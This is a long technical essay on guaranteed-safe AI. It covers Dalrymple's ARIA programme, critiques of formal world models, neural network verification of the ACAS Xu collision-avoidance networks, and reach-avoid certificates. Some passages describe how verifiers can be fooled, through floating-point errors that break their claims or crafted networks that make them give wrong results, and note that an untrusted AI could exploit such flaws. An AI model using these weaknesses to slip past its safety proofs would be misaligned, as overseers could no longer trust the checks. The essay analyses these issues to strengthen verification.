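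Dalrymple described the full mathematical object to the Future of Life Institute as a convex, downward-closed set of sub-probability distributions. "Convex" means that the set contains all mixtures of its members, and the probabilities in a sub-probability distribution may add up to less than one. He admitted that the combination of adjectives looks arbitrary, but he is persuaded because researchers with quite different aims arrived at equivalent mathematics. Joe Halpern, for example, wanted a theory of decisions for when experts disagree about the probabilities, while others were studying idealised agents or programming language design. Dalrymple thought the theory might be finished within a year and hoped for an implementation two years after that. He said the rest of his programme would still improve on current practice if it had to use an ordinary prior.

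The set of models still has to include the true one. An agent that leaves the batteries idle will always pass, however many models the engineers add, because the specification compares the agent with a controller that does nothing.

### Can anyone model the physical world well enough?

Nora Ammann, who helped coordinate the 2024 paper, answers Dickson and other critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. One of Dickson's main objections is that any guarantee will apply only to "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. His example is the Perseverance Mars lander, whose guarantee covered programming errors in the onboard software but not the landing itself or the chance that a faulty transistor would stop the software from running.

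Ammann agrees that the guarantees are about models, but she argues that a model can be vague and still be true. A model that specifies only that the temperature will stay below 50 degrees gives little information, but if the temperature does stay below 50, a proof can safely rely on that limit. Such a model is called a sound overapproximation. It includes everything the real system might do, along with much that it never will. In the battery model, for example, a minute of charging adds at most 5 points, so the proof covers a real gain of either 3.1 or 4.6 points.

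Dickson also objects that a proof about the real world would need detailed and complete data about the world's starting state. Ammann replies that only a model making exact predictions needs such data. For example, the battery's sensor might be wrong by up to 2 points. The original controller charges when the reading is 90, but the true level may then be 92, and a minute later it may be 97. If the designers lower the threshold to 88, the true level is at most 90 when charging starts and at most 95 a minute later. They can then prove the same limit without knowing the exact level, though some battery capacity goes unused. If the sensor could be wrong by 20 points, the threshold would have to fall to 70.

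I find this a good answer to the objection about data, but it depends on the designers knowing how wrong the sensor can be.

Measurements can support a limit of 2 points but can't prove it, so a proof that uses the limit is no more certain than the measurements.

Sound models can also be too loose to be useful. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who declined an offer to co-author the 2024 paper, wrote in a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that it is "risible" to claim that sound approximations tight enough to be useful are feasible. Simple methods do lose precision quickly. If *x* lies between 0 and 1, basic interval arithmetic gives a range of −1 to 1 for *x* − *x*, although the answer is always 0. Better methods track how quantities are related, but they require more computation and may become impossible to use on large neural networks. Ammann largely agrees about large networks.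 She wants guarantees for systems whose surroundings people can model, and does not expect anyone to prove theorems about the inside of a large AI model.

Hatfield-Dodds adds that monitoring an agent at runtime is an excellent idea, but would be pointless if its designers really believed they had a guarantee. Monitoring would still be useful in that case, because the guarantee holds only if the world behaves as the model allows, and a monitor can detect when it doesn't. He does have a point about the name, since "guaranteed safe" suggests more than a conditional proof can establish.

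Dalrymple and colleagues offer two more general defences. First, they argue that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and they at least write theirs down. This is a real advantage, because regulators can challenge an assumption only if they can find it, but it doesn't make the assumptions true. Second, they argue that an AI could pose a serious danger only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, which would mean the world is predictable enough to model. This is less convincing, because an attacker needs one plan that works and can adjust it along the way, whereas a safety proof has to cover every course of events in advance.

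Ammann's example of a table-tennis robot has a similar weakness. Google DeepMind trained the robot in a simulation. The hardest part to model was the contact between the ball and the bat's soft rubber, but an approximation with three extra springs was good enough for the robot to beat most people. As Ammann acknowledges, nobody has certified how large the approximation's errors can be. The example shows that a crude model can be good enough for performance, which is a lower standard than proof.

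### Viruses and approved lists

The disagreement is sharpest in biology. Dickson doubts that anyone will build a provably safe DNA synthesis machine, because predicting how dangerous a virus is would require simulating a whole body at the molecular level. Ammann replies, in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, that such a simulation would be needed only for an exact prediction, such as how often a patient will cough. To guarantee that a virus can't infect people, she suggests, it would be enough to check whether any pairing of a viral protein with a protein on the surface of human cells could let the virus in. If the virus had 10 proteins and human cells had 3,000 on their surfaces, there would be 30,000 pairs to check, each within a tiny patch of cell membrane.

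The test would reject some useful sequences, including some gene therapies, because they also have to enter cells. Ammann accepts this, and says that the wider defence system she builds on the test is too hard for current technology. The test also assumes that infection can be traced to one viral protein acting on one human protein, but herpes simplex enters cells by using several of its proteins together. A pairwise check might clear each of these proteins, in which case the approximation would be unsound and the proof would not show it.

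Steve Omohundro, commenting on Ammann's reply, proposes that a safety board draw up a list of permitted DNA sequences and that the machine come with a proof that it can't make anything else. The proof would need a model of the machine and of how someone might tamper with it, but not of the human body. People would still have to judge which sequences are dangerous, as they do now. The drawback is that researchers couldn't make a new sequence until the board had approved it.

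Dickson's remaining question about hardware applies to this machine too. How can anyone know that it is the one in the proof? Ammann suggests using cryptographic methods to tie a proof to a particular system, together with hardware that reveals tampering. Dalrymple and colleagues explain that Tegmark and Omohundro would build up from simple sensors and chips, each with its own proof. These measures make it harder to substitute a different machine, but the world model would still have to include manufacturing defects, with measured failure rates.

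### Deciding what counts as harm

Even with a perfect world model, people would still have to decide what the agent must not do. The sample specification covers only harm that would not have happened if the agent had done nothing. If the battery controller has sold all its energy on a winter evening and a hospital loses power, the specification doesn't count the harm to patients against the controller, because idle batteries would not have supplied the hospital either.

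The engineers could instead compare the controller with the grid's human operators. The harm would then count if the operators would have kept some energy in reserve. But any harm the operators would also have caused would not count against the controller. Engineers can't use a proof to decide which comparison is right, because the choice is a value judgement.

Philosophers and computer scientists, including Halpern, have proposed formal definitions of harm and causation, but nobody has a definition that works for every situation. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss several ways to get by without one:

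- **Describe the whole system.** Nobody can write a formal definition of a pedestrian in terms of camera pixels, but engineers can require that the car not hit anyone. The proof then has to allow for mistakes by the camera software.
- **Learn the specification from data.** An AI system could infer what people want from their choices. Even unlimited data are usually compatible with several different answers, though, and people generally can't read what the system has learned.
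- **Use a cautious substitute.** A rule can be stricter than safety requires, such as a rule that the agent must have no incentive to influence the outside world. The danger is that no useful agent will satisfy it.

In an online discussion of the paper, one supporter said that if the approach failed, it would most likely be because it produced an AI that does nothing. The supporter thought some ambitious tasks could avoid this, such as installing solar panels with robots that must not hurt animals or permanently alter existing structures, and that speak to people only from a fixed script. An agent that does nothing is a much better failure than a dangerous one, but companies won't pay for it.

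Auditors can't see everything a specification permits just by reading it, so they need examples. ARIA's plan already includes code review, plain-language explanations and a search for permitted outcomes that people would find distressing. Dalrymple and colleagues add that AI systems could look for cases in which two candidate specifications disagree. The hospital evening is such a case, because whether the harm counts depends on the choice of comparison. A fire officer or a nurse could give a useful opinion about that evening even if they couldn't read the formula.

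This method works best when people recognise a bad outcome as soon as they see it, and less well for slow or technical damage, such as a charging pattern that makes batteries more likely to catch fire after eight years. Cryptography gives another reason for caution. A critic who used to work on security proofs notes that cryptographers needed decades to define concepts that seem much simpler than safety, and still sometimes prove a scheme secure under a definition that turns out to be wrong.

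### How far narrow tasks help

Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates of guaranteed safe AI discuss closed, well-understood settings when they argue that it is feasible, but powerful general AI when they argue that it is important. The examples in the 2024 paper do cover a very wide range, including translating a program from C into Rust, medical diagnosis and stabilising the climate. The specification for the translation requires the two programs to behave in the same way and the new one to be free of certain security flaws. Diagnosis needs a model of the human body. It is hard to see what we could learn about diagnosis or the climate from a proof about the translation.

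Ammann defines the scope more carefully in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She thinks the approach suits settings that scientists understand well and that chaotic dynamics don't dominate, such as electricity grids and supply chains, but not problems that depend on what particular people do. A grid serves millions of people, whose total demand is fairly predictable even though no single household's is. A household robot has to deal with one family, whose behavior is less predictable.

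Within this scope, narrow tasks avoid much of the criticism. Designers have fewer quantities to measure and can allow for errors in each. They can often replace "harm" with a list of physical limits or approved DNA sequences. The model can also allow any human behaviour, so that the proof holds whatever people do. This works for a battery whose customers may draw power at any time, but not for a car, because a pedestrian could always step out too late for the car to stop. The car's designers would have to exclude some pedestrian behaviour, and the proof would then depend on the claim that people don't behave that way.

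Narrowing the task doesn't protect against mechanisms nobody has thought of, and it can hide effects outside the chosen setting. Suppose engineers verify a battery controller for one region, using a model in which neighbouring regions behave as they do today. The proof is valid, but then 1,000 regions install similar controllers. On the first cold evening, they all respond to the same forecast and start charging at once. Each controller meets its specification in its own model, but the models are all wrong because the other regions have changed their behaviour. Dalrymple and colleagues say that designers should expect powerful AI to create unfamiliar situations. A narrow world model is particularly vulnerable to such changes because it treats almost everything outside the task as fixed.

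It is also unclear how much AI will help with the modelling. Dickson expects AI to help with proofs, but says that many of the greatest difficulties come earlier, in modelling and specification. Ammann points to WorldCoder, a system in which a language model writes a model of its environment as a program. He also cites miniF2F, a benchmark of formal mathematics problems, where success rates rose from 26 to 63 percent in a year. The miniF2F result doesn't address Dickson's point, because the benchmark supplies the statements to be proved. WorldCoder is more relevant, but modelling a simple simulated environment is much easier than modelling a power grid well enough for experts to sign off on the model.

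Dalrymple's programme has since turned towards cybersecurity, citing the rapid advance of frontier AI. In cybersecurity, the world model can often consist of a program, its inputs and an attacker's abilities. ARIA still lists grid balancing, supply chains and clinical trials among the areas that could benefit.

### A bet about a lock

We would learn more from one small physical test than from further argument. Omohundro and Ben Goldhaber, another author of the 2024 paper, suggested designing a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it. Designing a lock is about as narrow as a physical task can be, because a lock has few parts, engineers understand its mechanics, and its purpose can be stated in one sentence.

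Hatfield-Dodds bet one of the paper's authors $10,000 against $1,000 that nobody would try, or that the attempt would fail. He wins if, by the end of 2026, there is no formally verified lock design that rules out mechanical picking, or if nobody has made three working copies. If the locks exist, experts can see the design in advance and have until the end of 2027 to pick one. The design must also allow at least a thousand different keys, so that the lock could be used in practice.

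Even here, the specification was open to question, and other participants asked what would count as picking. Someone might build a device that looks like a key but has adjustable cuts and pressure sensors, and a proof about ordinary lockpicks might not cover it. Omohundro proposed changing the design to physically separate the part of the lock that reads the key from the part that checks it, so that nothing an attacker can reach reveals the correct pattern. The two sides left any dispute about definitions to an arbiter.

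The author who took the bet did not concede, but later put the chance of winning below 10 percent because no relevant project had started in the previous six months. A loss for that reason would leave open whether such a lock is possible, since nobody would have made the attempt in time.

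## ACAS Xu: neural networks for aircraft collision avoidance

Most of the agents in ARIA's plan would contain neural networks, which are much harder to reason about than a lock. The standard test case for proofs about neural networks is ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft when to turn to avoid another aircraft. It has a narrow, obvious purpose and only seven inputs. Researchers have been checking its networks against written safety properties since 2017.

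### From a lookup table to 45 networks

Large commercial aircraft worldwide must carry a collision avoidance system called TCAS. For ACAS X, a newer family of systems, a computer works out the advice in advance by searching for rules that make collisions unlikely without too many needless alerts. ACAS Xu is the version for unmanned aircraft. Its advice originally filled a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, and there were doubts about whether certified aircraft hardware had enough memory to hold it. The developers therefore trained neural networks to imitate the table. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes the result as an early prototype made up of 45 networks that together take up less than 3 megabytes.

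Each network takes five numbers as input: the distance to the other aircraft (the "intruder"), its direction, its relative heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The choice of network depends on the remaining two quantities: the previous advisory, which has five possible values, and the time until the aircraft are no longer safely separated in height, which the developers rounded to one of nine values. The network scores five advisories: clear of conflict, a weak left or right turn (1.5 degrees per second), and a strong left or right turn (3 degrees per second). The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

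People can check a table entry by entry, but a network also produces outputs for the situations between entries, which nobody has checked. Certification of earlier versions relied partly on 1.5 million simulated encounters, which also leave the situations between them untested.

### Splitting a network into cases

Each ACAS Xu network contains 300 simple units called ReLUs. A ReLU computes a weighted sum, *z*, of numbers from the previous layer. It outputs *z* if *z* is positive and 0 otherwise, so ReLU(*z*) = max(0, *z*).

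A ReLU is linear on each side of zero. Once we know which side each ReLU's input is on, the network reduces to linear equations, and the standard simplex algorithm can decide whether any permitted input leads to a forbidden output. A verifier can therefore check each combination of sides for a counterexample, and the property holds if there is none.

Katz and colleagues illustrate their method on a network with one input *x*, two ReLUs and one output *y*. The first ReLU receives *x*, the second receives −*x*, and *y* is the sum of their outputs. Suppose *x* lies between −1 and 1, and we want to prove that *y* never exceeds 1.

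1. If *x* is at least 0, the first ReLU outputs *x*. The second receives a number that isn't positive and outputs 0. So *y* = *x*, which is at most 1.
2. If *x* is below 0, the first ReLU outputs 0 and the second outputs −*x*. So *y* = −*x*, which is also at most 1.

Two ReLUs have four combinations of on and off, but here splitting on the first also settled the second. This matters in larger networks, because 300 ReLUs have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations. Reluplex, the program Katz and colleagues built, recalculates the possible range of each ReLU as it goes. They often found that splitting on about a tenth of the ReLUs settled all the others.

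Reluplex also delays splitting. It starts with trial values that break some of the rules, then fixes the violations one at a time. Suppose it is looking for an *x* between 0 and 1 that makes *y* at least 0.5. It first sets everything to 0, which makes *y* too small, so it raises *y* to 0.5. The first ReLU's output must then also be 0.5, and so must its input, *x*. The second ReLU now receives −0.5 and correctly outputs 0. All the rules now hold, so Reluplex has found an answer without splitting. It splits on a ReLU only after repairing it five times.

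No known verification method is fast on every network. Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete by showing how to turn logic puzzles into networks. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the expression 1 − max(0, 1 − (*a* + *b* + *c*)) equals 1 when at least one of *a*, *b* and *c* is true, and 0 when none is. A network can combine thousands of such conditions. A verifier that was fast on every network would solve all these puzzles quickly, and most computer scientists believe that no program can do that.

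The proof of NP-completeness also shows that a counterexample is easier to check than a claim that none exists. Anyone can run the network on a counterexample, but proving that none exists may require covering an enormous number of cases.

### Ten properties

Katz and colleagues checked ten properties of the 45 networks. Some applied to nearly all of them and others to only one.

| Property | Networks checked | Result | Total time |
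|---|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is far away and much slower, "clear of conflict" scores below a set limit | 45 | True for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| In the same conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | True for 1, false for 35 | 23 hours |
| If the intruder is close, straight ahead and approaching, the advisory is not "clear of conflict" | 42 | True for all | 8 hours |
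| The same, if the intruder is moving away but more slowly | 42 | True for all | 3.5 hours |
| Four properties of particular situations, such as a strong right turn when an intruder is near and approaching from the left | 1 each | True | 5 to 50 hours each |
| With a large vertical separation, the network never advises a strong turn | 1 | No answer | Timed out |
| With a large vertical separation and a previous weak left, the advisory is weak left or "clear of conflict" | 1 | False | 11 hours |

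Before Reluplex, specialised tools could handle only very small networks, such as those with a single layer of 10 to 20 units between input and output. The widely used solver Z3 solved none of eight simpler questions about the ACAS Xu networks in four hours, while Reluplex took at most 93 seconds on each.

Of the two false properties, the last exposed a real disagreement between a network and the lookup table, which simulations had also revealed, and the researchers planned to retrain the network. The second property failed on 35 networks. They strongly favour repeating their previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. This behaviour turned out to be acceptable, so the requirement was wrong, even though experts had written it for a system with only seven inputs. When a proof fails, people have to decide whether to correct the network or the specification.

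### From advisories to flights

Each of the ten properties applies to a single advisory rather than a sequence of advisories. Suppose an intruder is approaching head-on and the system advises a weak left turn, then a weak right turn, then a weak left turn again. The system satisfies the third property because it never advises "clear of conflict", but the aircraft keeps flying roughly straight ahead.

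Engineers call such properties open-loop. A closed-loop analysis also includes the aircraft's movement, because each turn changes the readings used for the next advisory. Katz and colleagues knew they had not done this analysis and hoped later work would.

Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, analysed whether networks inspired by ACAS X would keep aircraft safe throughout an encounter. They used Reluplex and a similar tool to bound the networks' outputs, then calculated every way an encounter could develop if the aircraft followed the advisories and manoeuvred only within set limits. Under those limits, they proved the networks safe, both for advisories to turn and for advisories to climb or descend. Potentially unsafe encounters appeared when they relaxed the limits, but they could restore the guarantee by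 changing the controller, for example by making it issue alerts more readily.

The early ACAS Xu prototype did worse. Bak and Tran, in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022), divided the possible states into small cells and worked backwards from unsafe ones. In one encounter they traced, the intruder is about 4,200 feet behind with 16 seconds left before the aircraft lose their vertical separation. The networks advise a weak right turn for nine seconds, while the distance shrinks to 2,300 feet, before advising a strong one. Two seconds later the distance is below 1,800 feet.

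The two results are compatible because they concern different networks and rest on different assumptions about flight. But the second gives reason for caution about open-loop proofs, since most of the properties that Katz and colleagues checked on the prototype were true.

A closed-loop result can also be a probability. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) derives probabilistic guarantees for networks that advise climbing or descending. These guarantees depend on a model of how likely the aircraft are to move in various ways, so they have the same weakness as the battery guarantee that relied on an assumed chance of a surge.

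### Rounding errors

Reluplex treats a network as a formula about exact numbers, but a processor keeps only a limited number of digits. In standard double precision, which keeps about 16, adding 1 to 10¹⁶ gives 10¹⁶ again. Subtracting 10¹⁶ then gives 0, whereas subtracting it before adding 1 gives 1. So two programs that compute the same formula in different orders can give different results.

The verifier, Reluplex, also rounded numbers in its calculations. It measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and rebuilt its equations if the error exceeded one millionth. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this made the results more credible but did not guarantee that they were correct.

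Jia and Rinard (2020) showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that floating-point errors can matter in practice. They studied robustness, the property that small changes to an input do not change the network's answer. They found inputs that contradicted one verifier's robustness claims about an existing network, and they constructed networks that made another verifier give wrong results.

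The second attack is more worrying for ARIA's plan, in which the untrusted research AI designs the network.

One remedy is to make the verifier allow for the worst possible rounding, though this loosens the bounds. Another is to verify the program that actually runs. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tests whether general software verifiers can do this, using 912 pieces of code that range from a single unit to a complete network. If they can, this would cover part of the work that Dalrymple left to a "stretch goal", namely showing that the installed program matches the verified network.

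### Bound propagation

Verification is now much faster. Since 2020, researchers have compared their verifiers in an annual competition called VNN-COMP. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools answered all 186 ACAS Xu questions within the limit of 116 seconds per question. One of them, PyRAT, needed less than three seconds for each of the 45 checks of the first property, on which Reluplex had spent 110 hours without finishing. Faster hardware accounts for part of the difference, but the methods have also changed.

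The best tools now use bound propagation, which carries the range of possible inputs through the network layer by layer. The simplest form of this method could not prove that *y* is at most 1 for the network with two ReLUs. Each ReLU outputs something between 0 and 1, so the upper bound it computes for their sum is 2.

A better version tracks how each quantity depends on the input and encloses every ReLU between two straight lines. When *x* is between −1 and 1, the first ReLU's output is at most (1 + *x*)/2 and the second's is at most (1 − *x*)/2. Adding these two bounds cancels *x* and leaves 1. This proves the claim without splitting into cases, and graphics processors can do such calculations for many cases at once.

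In larger networks, the bounds from the straight lines are usually loose. If they are too loose to decide the question, the verifier uses branch and bound, as in the earlier example of battery temperatures, and splits either the input range or a ReLU. The competition's winner, α,β-CROWN, also adjusts the slopes of the lines to make the bounds as tight as possible. In the main track, it answered 3,164 of 3,373 questions.

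The largest network in the competition was VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters (the numbers adjusted in training). α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties specified for the network. Each property concerns changes to a given picture, with some allowing changes to a single pixel and others to the whole image.

Other networks were much harder to verify. No tool answered more than 38 of the 60 questions about one set of image classifiers, although the set's designer had deliberately included questions that α,β-CROWN could not answer in 1,000 seconds. Vision transformers, which share their basic design with language models, were also difficult. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of 200 properties, even though these networks had only about 70,000 parameters.

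The tool ACT, which came tenth overall, reported proofs of all 200. The competition results don't show whether the additional proofs are sound. The test's designers had removed nearly all the cases in which they could find a counterexample, so a false claim would probably go unnoticed. On other tests, the organisers recorded ten wrong answers from ACT, 94 from the tool in fourth place and one from the winner, counting counterexamples that failed their check.

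The competition requires tools to provide a counterexample when they report that a property is false, but not a certificate when they report that it is true. Ladner and colleagues call such certificates a longer-term goal, and some researchers have begun to produce them. ARIA's plan needs them now, because without them, people have to trust the entire verifier.

Vibecheck, the tool in second place, makes this more pressing because its developers created it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. It answered 3,108 questions in the main track, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers. An AI system can evidently help write an excellent verifier, but a clean record in a competition doesn't rule out a flaw that an untrusted AI could find.

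### How large a controller needs to be

Even VGGNet16 is tiny next to the largest language models. That would be a serious objection if anyone wanted to verify a chatbot, but many controllers are far smaller than VGGNet16. The competition included several:

| Task | Parameters | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a simulated drone stable in two dimensions | 275 | 80 of 80 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
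| Steering an aircraft along a taxiway | 203,000 | 60 of 60 |
| Predicting good settings for a power grid | 4,000 to 680,000 | 68 of 69 |

So the size of the network need not be the main obstacle for special-purpose agents. The grid networks are particularly relevant to Dalrymple's example. They have up to 402 inputs, and a controller for 200 batteries would have 400 if it read one charge level and one temperature from each. The properties require that the predicted settings violate no limit on power lines, generators or voltages by more than a small tolerance.

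These proofs are still much weaker than the fleet would need. Each one covers only demand close to a single known pattern at a single moment, while the fleet's specification covers every permitted starting state and a whole day, during which the controller makes 1,440 decisions. *ARCH-COMP26 AINNCS*, by Sasaki and colleagues, describes a separate competition that tests closed-loop behaviour, but only four tools took part in 2026, compared with 13 in VNN-COMP. Reach-avoid certificates, the subject of the next section, are one way to prove what a controller does over time.

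The taxiing controller has a different limitation. It steers using camera images, and nobody can specify which images a real runway might produce. Its designers therefore placed a second neural network in front of it, which generates an image from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that represent variations in the surroundings. The verifier then has only four inputs to check, but the proof covers only images that the second network can generate, and sunlight on the lens could produce one that it can't.

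## Reach-avoid certificates: training a controller together with its proof

A battery controller that makes 1,440 decisions a day needs a proof that covers the whole day. Chance affects every step, and the possible outcomes multiply with each decision, so nobody can list them all. A reach-avoid certificate reduces the problem to single steps, using a function that assigns a number to every state. If that number tends to fall at each step, this limits what can happen over any length of time.

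*Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2022) trains two neural networks together, a controller and its certificate. The system must reach a set of target states without first entering a set of unsafe ones. A self-driving car, for example, has to reach its destination without leaving its lane. The system is subject to random disturbances, so the proof must show that it succeeds with probability at least *p*.

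### Four conditions on one function

A function *V* is a certificate for the probability *p* if it meets four conditions:

1. *V* is never negative.
2. *V* is at most 1 at every starting state.
3. *V* is at least 1/(1 − *p*) at every unsafe state.
4. At every state outside the target where *V* is at most 1/(1 − *p*), the expected value of *V* one step later is lower than its present value by at least some fixed amount ε > 0.

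If *p* is 0.99, then 1/(1 − *p*) is 100, so the system can become unsafe only if *V*, which tends to fall, rises a hundredfold.

This gives a probability because *V* behaves like a gambler's money in a game that loses money on average. The gambler starts with at most 1, can't go into debt, and stops on reaching either the target or a fortune of at least 1/(1 − *p*). Gamblers therefore leave with at most 1 on average. If a fraction *q* of them leave with the fortune, they contribute at least *q*/(1 − *p*) to that average, and the rest contribute at least zero. So *q*/(1 − *p*) is at most 1, which means *q* is at most 1 − *p*.

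Condition 4 also makes the game end with probability 1. The gambler starts with at most 1 and loses at least ε per step on average, so the average number of steps is at most 1/ε. A run therefore ends at either the target or the fortune, and it ends at the target with probability at least *p*. A supermartingale is a quantity whose expected next value never exceeds its present value, so Žikelić and colleagues call their certificates reach-avoid supermartingales.

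### An example with one variable

Suppose the state is a single number *x*. At each step the controller halves *x*, and then random noise adds or subtracts 1 with equal probability. The system starts between −3 and 3, the target is everything between −2 and 2, and a state is unsafe if it is 10 or more from zero. Let *V* = *x*²/9.

- A square is never negative.
- At a starting state, *x*² is at most 9, so *V* is at most 1.
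- At an unsafe state, *x*² is at least 100, so *V* is at least 100/9. Setting 1/(1 − *p*) = 100/9 gives 1 − *p* = 0.09 and *p* = 0.91.
- The next state is 0.5*x* + 1 or 0.5*x* − 1. The average of their squares is 0.25*x*² + 1, so *V* falls on average by (0.75*x*² − 1)/9. Outside the target, *x*² is more than 4, and the fall is more than 2/9.

The system therefore reaches the target safely with probability at least 0.91. The true probability is 1, because from a state between 2 and 3, a subtraction puts *x* in the target and an addition leaves it between 2 and 2.5. So *x* never gets near 10, and it has an even chance of reaching the target at each step.

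The bound is cautious because the argument uses only the average of *V*, not how far *x* can jump. With *V* = *x*⁴/81 as the certificate for the same controller, the conditions still hold and *p* rises to about 0.992. Higher even powers bring *p* arbitrarily close to 1, but never to exactly 1, because 1/(1 − *p*) would then be infinite. A low proved probability may therefore be due to a poor certificate rather than a poor controller.

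### How the two networks learn

For realistic systems, nobody can guess *V* as easily as this. Žikelić and colleagues search for it with a loop, much like the one Dalrymple describes for Safeguarded AI:

1. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives the controller a reasonable start, with a reward for being in the target and a penalty for being unsafe.
2. The certificate network trains on a grid of states. It incurs a penalty wherever it breaks one of the conditions. The form of its last layer ensures that its output is never negative.
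3. A verifier checks the conditions over the whole state space.
4. If the verifier finds violations, the loop adds those states to the training data, trains both networks again and makes the grid finer. It stops when the verifier finds none or when time runs out.

Condition 4 is the hard one for the verifier to check because it must hold at infinitely many states. The verifier checks a slightly stricter condition at the grid points, then uses a limit on how steep the functions are to show that condition 4 also holds between them.

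In the example, the grid covers the states between −10 and 10, with points 0.1 apart. The slope of *V* is at most 20/9 there, and moving *x* by some distance moves the next state by half as much, so the expected fall in *V* changes by at most 20/9 × 1.5, or about 3.3, per unit of *x*. Every state is within 0.05 of a grid point, so the fall there is within 0.17 of the fall at the nearest grid point. The fall is at least 0.22 at grid points on the edge of the target or outside it, so it is also positive at the states between them.

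Steep networks would need a finer grid, so the training also penalises steepness. Penalising steepness is one way to get the easily analysed networks that Dalrymple wants.

### What the experiments proved

Žikelić and colleagues tested the method on a simple system with two state variables, a pendulum that the controller must balance upright despite random disturbances, and an agent that must get past two obstacles. Each network had two hidden layers of 128 units, and each run was limited to three hours. For comparison, they adapted an earlier method that trains a certificate only for reaching the target, then works out what that certificate implies about safety.

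| Task | Earlier method | Reach-avoid certificate | Reach-avoid certificate, poorly trained controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-variable system | 83.4% | 93.3% | 96.7% |
| Pendulum | 47.9% | 92.1% | Failed |
| Two obstacles | Failed | 90.4% | 80.9% |

The last column shows whether the loop can repair a controller that has had only a fifth of the usual initial training. The researchers could not prove anything for any of the three tasks when they froze such a controller and trained only the certificate, but they succeeded on two when they let the loop change the controller as well. So a developer who trains a controller first and looks for a proof later may find none, even if a small change to the controller would have made one possible.

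These probabilities are far too low for dangerous equipment. A proved probability of 93.3 percent still allows failure in about one run in 15. The limit for the example battery fleet was one in a million per day.

### The price of more variables and smaller risks

The grid in the example has 201 points. With two variables and the same spacing it would have about 40,000, and with four about 1.6 billion. The fleet of 200 batteries has 400 variables, so even two grid points per variable would give 2⁴⁰⁰ points, a number with 121 digits.

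Verifying a smaller risk also takes more computation, because *V* must rise further between the starting states and the unsafe ones. In the example, the power in *V* has to rise from 2 to 12 to bring the permitted risk below one in a million. The new function has a steepness of more than two million near 10 and is almost flat near the target. A verifier that used one steepness limit and one spacing throughout would need nearly nine billion grid points for this single variable. Using a fine grid only where *V* is steep would require far fewer points, but the number would still multiply with every added variable.

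Developers can avoid the grid if they accept a statistical estimate instead of a proof. *SMC-ES* (2026) trains neural controllers for high-dimensional tasks and checks them by statistical model checking, which estimates from simulated runs how often a controller meets its specification. The paper calls the results "formally verified", although they are based on a sample of runs.

### Splitting a task into stages

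*Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2023) breaks a long task into shorter ones. In its test, an agent has to cross a square floor plan of nine rooms, from one corner room to the opposite one, without touching a wall, while random noise disturbs each step. The original method could not prove anything about the whole journey, and the controller it started from sometimes hit a wall.

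The new algorithm treats each trip from one room to another as a separate task with its own controller and certificate. The arrival area of one trip is the starting area of the next, so the guaranteed probability for a route is the product of the probabilities for its trips. With a limit of four hours per trip, the algorithm certified nine trips, with guaranteed probabilities from 57.7 to 75.1 percent. The best complete route had three trips, at 72.3, 61.5 and 74.5 percent, which gives about 33 percent for the whole route.

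In simulation, the three controllers never touched a wall, so the true probability is probably much higher than the proven bound. But the guarantees for each trip multiply, so a guarantee of 99 percent over three trips requires about 99.7 percent for each. The sequel proves a better bound from the same kind of certificate, which makes such figures easier to reach. *V* can rise only by a limited amount in one step, so it needs many steps to reach an unsafe level, and it tends to shrink at each of them. With typical values for the nine rooms, a guarantee of 99.9 percent requires *V* to reach about 100 at the unsafe states, compared with 1,000 under the original bound.

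Splitting a journey into stages makes each proof shorter, but every stage still has the same variables. This splitting could help verify a controller that runs one battery over a long day. For 200 batteries, engineers would also have to split the fleet into parts that hardly affect each other, which is difficult when the batteries share power lines.

### Lyapunov functions and barriers

Reach-avoid certificates extend two older tools that were designed for systems without randomness. A Lyapunov function is zero at a resting point, positive everywhere else, and falls along every path, which shows that the system settles at that point. A barrier certificate separates the starting states from the unsafe ones with a boundary that no path can cross. The proof that the battery's charge level never exceeds 95 percent is a simple barrier argument.

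Engineers traditionally found such functions by hand or by optimising the coefficients of a polynomial. In 2020, *Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks* instead used a loop that alternated between training a neural network and checking it. In one example, an SMT solver (a program that searches for values satisfying a set of formulas) found a state that violated the conditions. The network was retrained with that state included, failed at a different state, and passed on the third attempt. *Automated and Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier Certificates for Dynamical Models* (2020) extended this approach to barriers, and *Neural Model Checking* (2024) applied a similar loop to hardware designs.

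### Language models that propose certificates

The loop can use candidates from any source, so researchers have begun to replace the training algorithm with a language model. *BarrierBench* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2025) contains 100 systems with one to eight state variables. For 68 of them, the language model has to design a controller as well as a barrier. It receives a similar solved problem, if there is one, and proposes a formula. A quick test on 5,000 states eliminates bad candidates, and an SMT solver then looks for violations among all states. If there are counterexamples, the model receives them and tries again.

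Claude Sonnet 4 solved 90 of the 100 problems this way, compared with 41 when given a single prompt and no feedback. ChatGPT-4o solved 46, compared with 17.

Some of the problems are very easy. In one, each step turns the pair (*x*, *y*) into (−0.01*y*, 0.01*x*), so its distance from zero shrinks to a hundredth of what it was. At the starting states, *x*² + *y*² is at most 0.46, and at the unsafe states it is at least 0.56. The model correctly proposed the circle *x*² + *y*² = 0.5.

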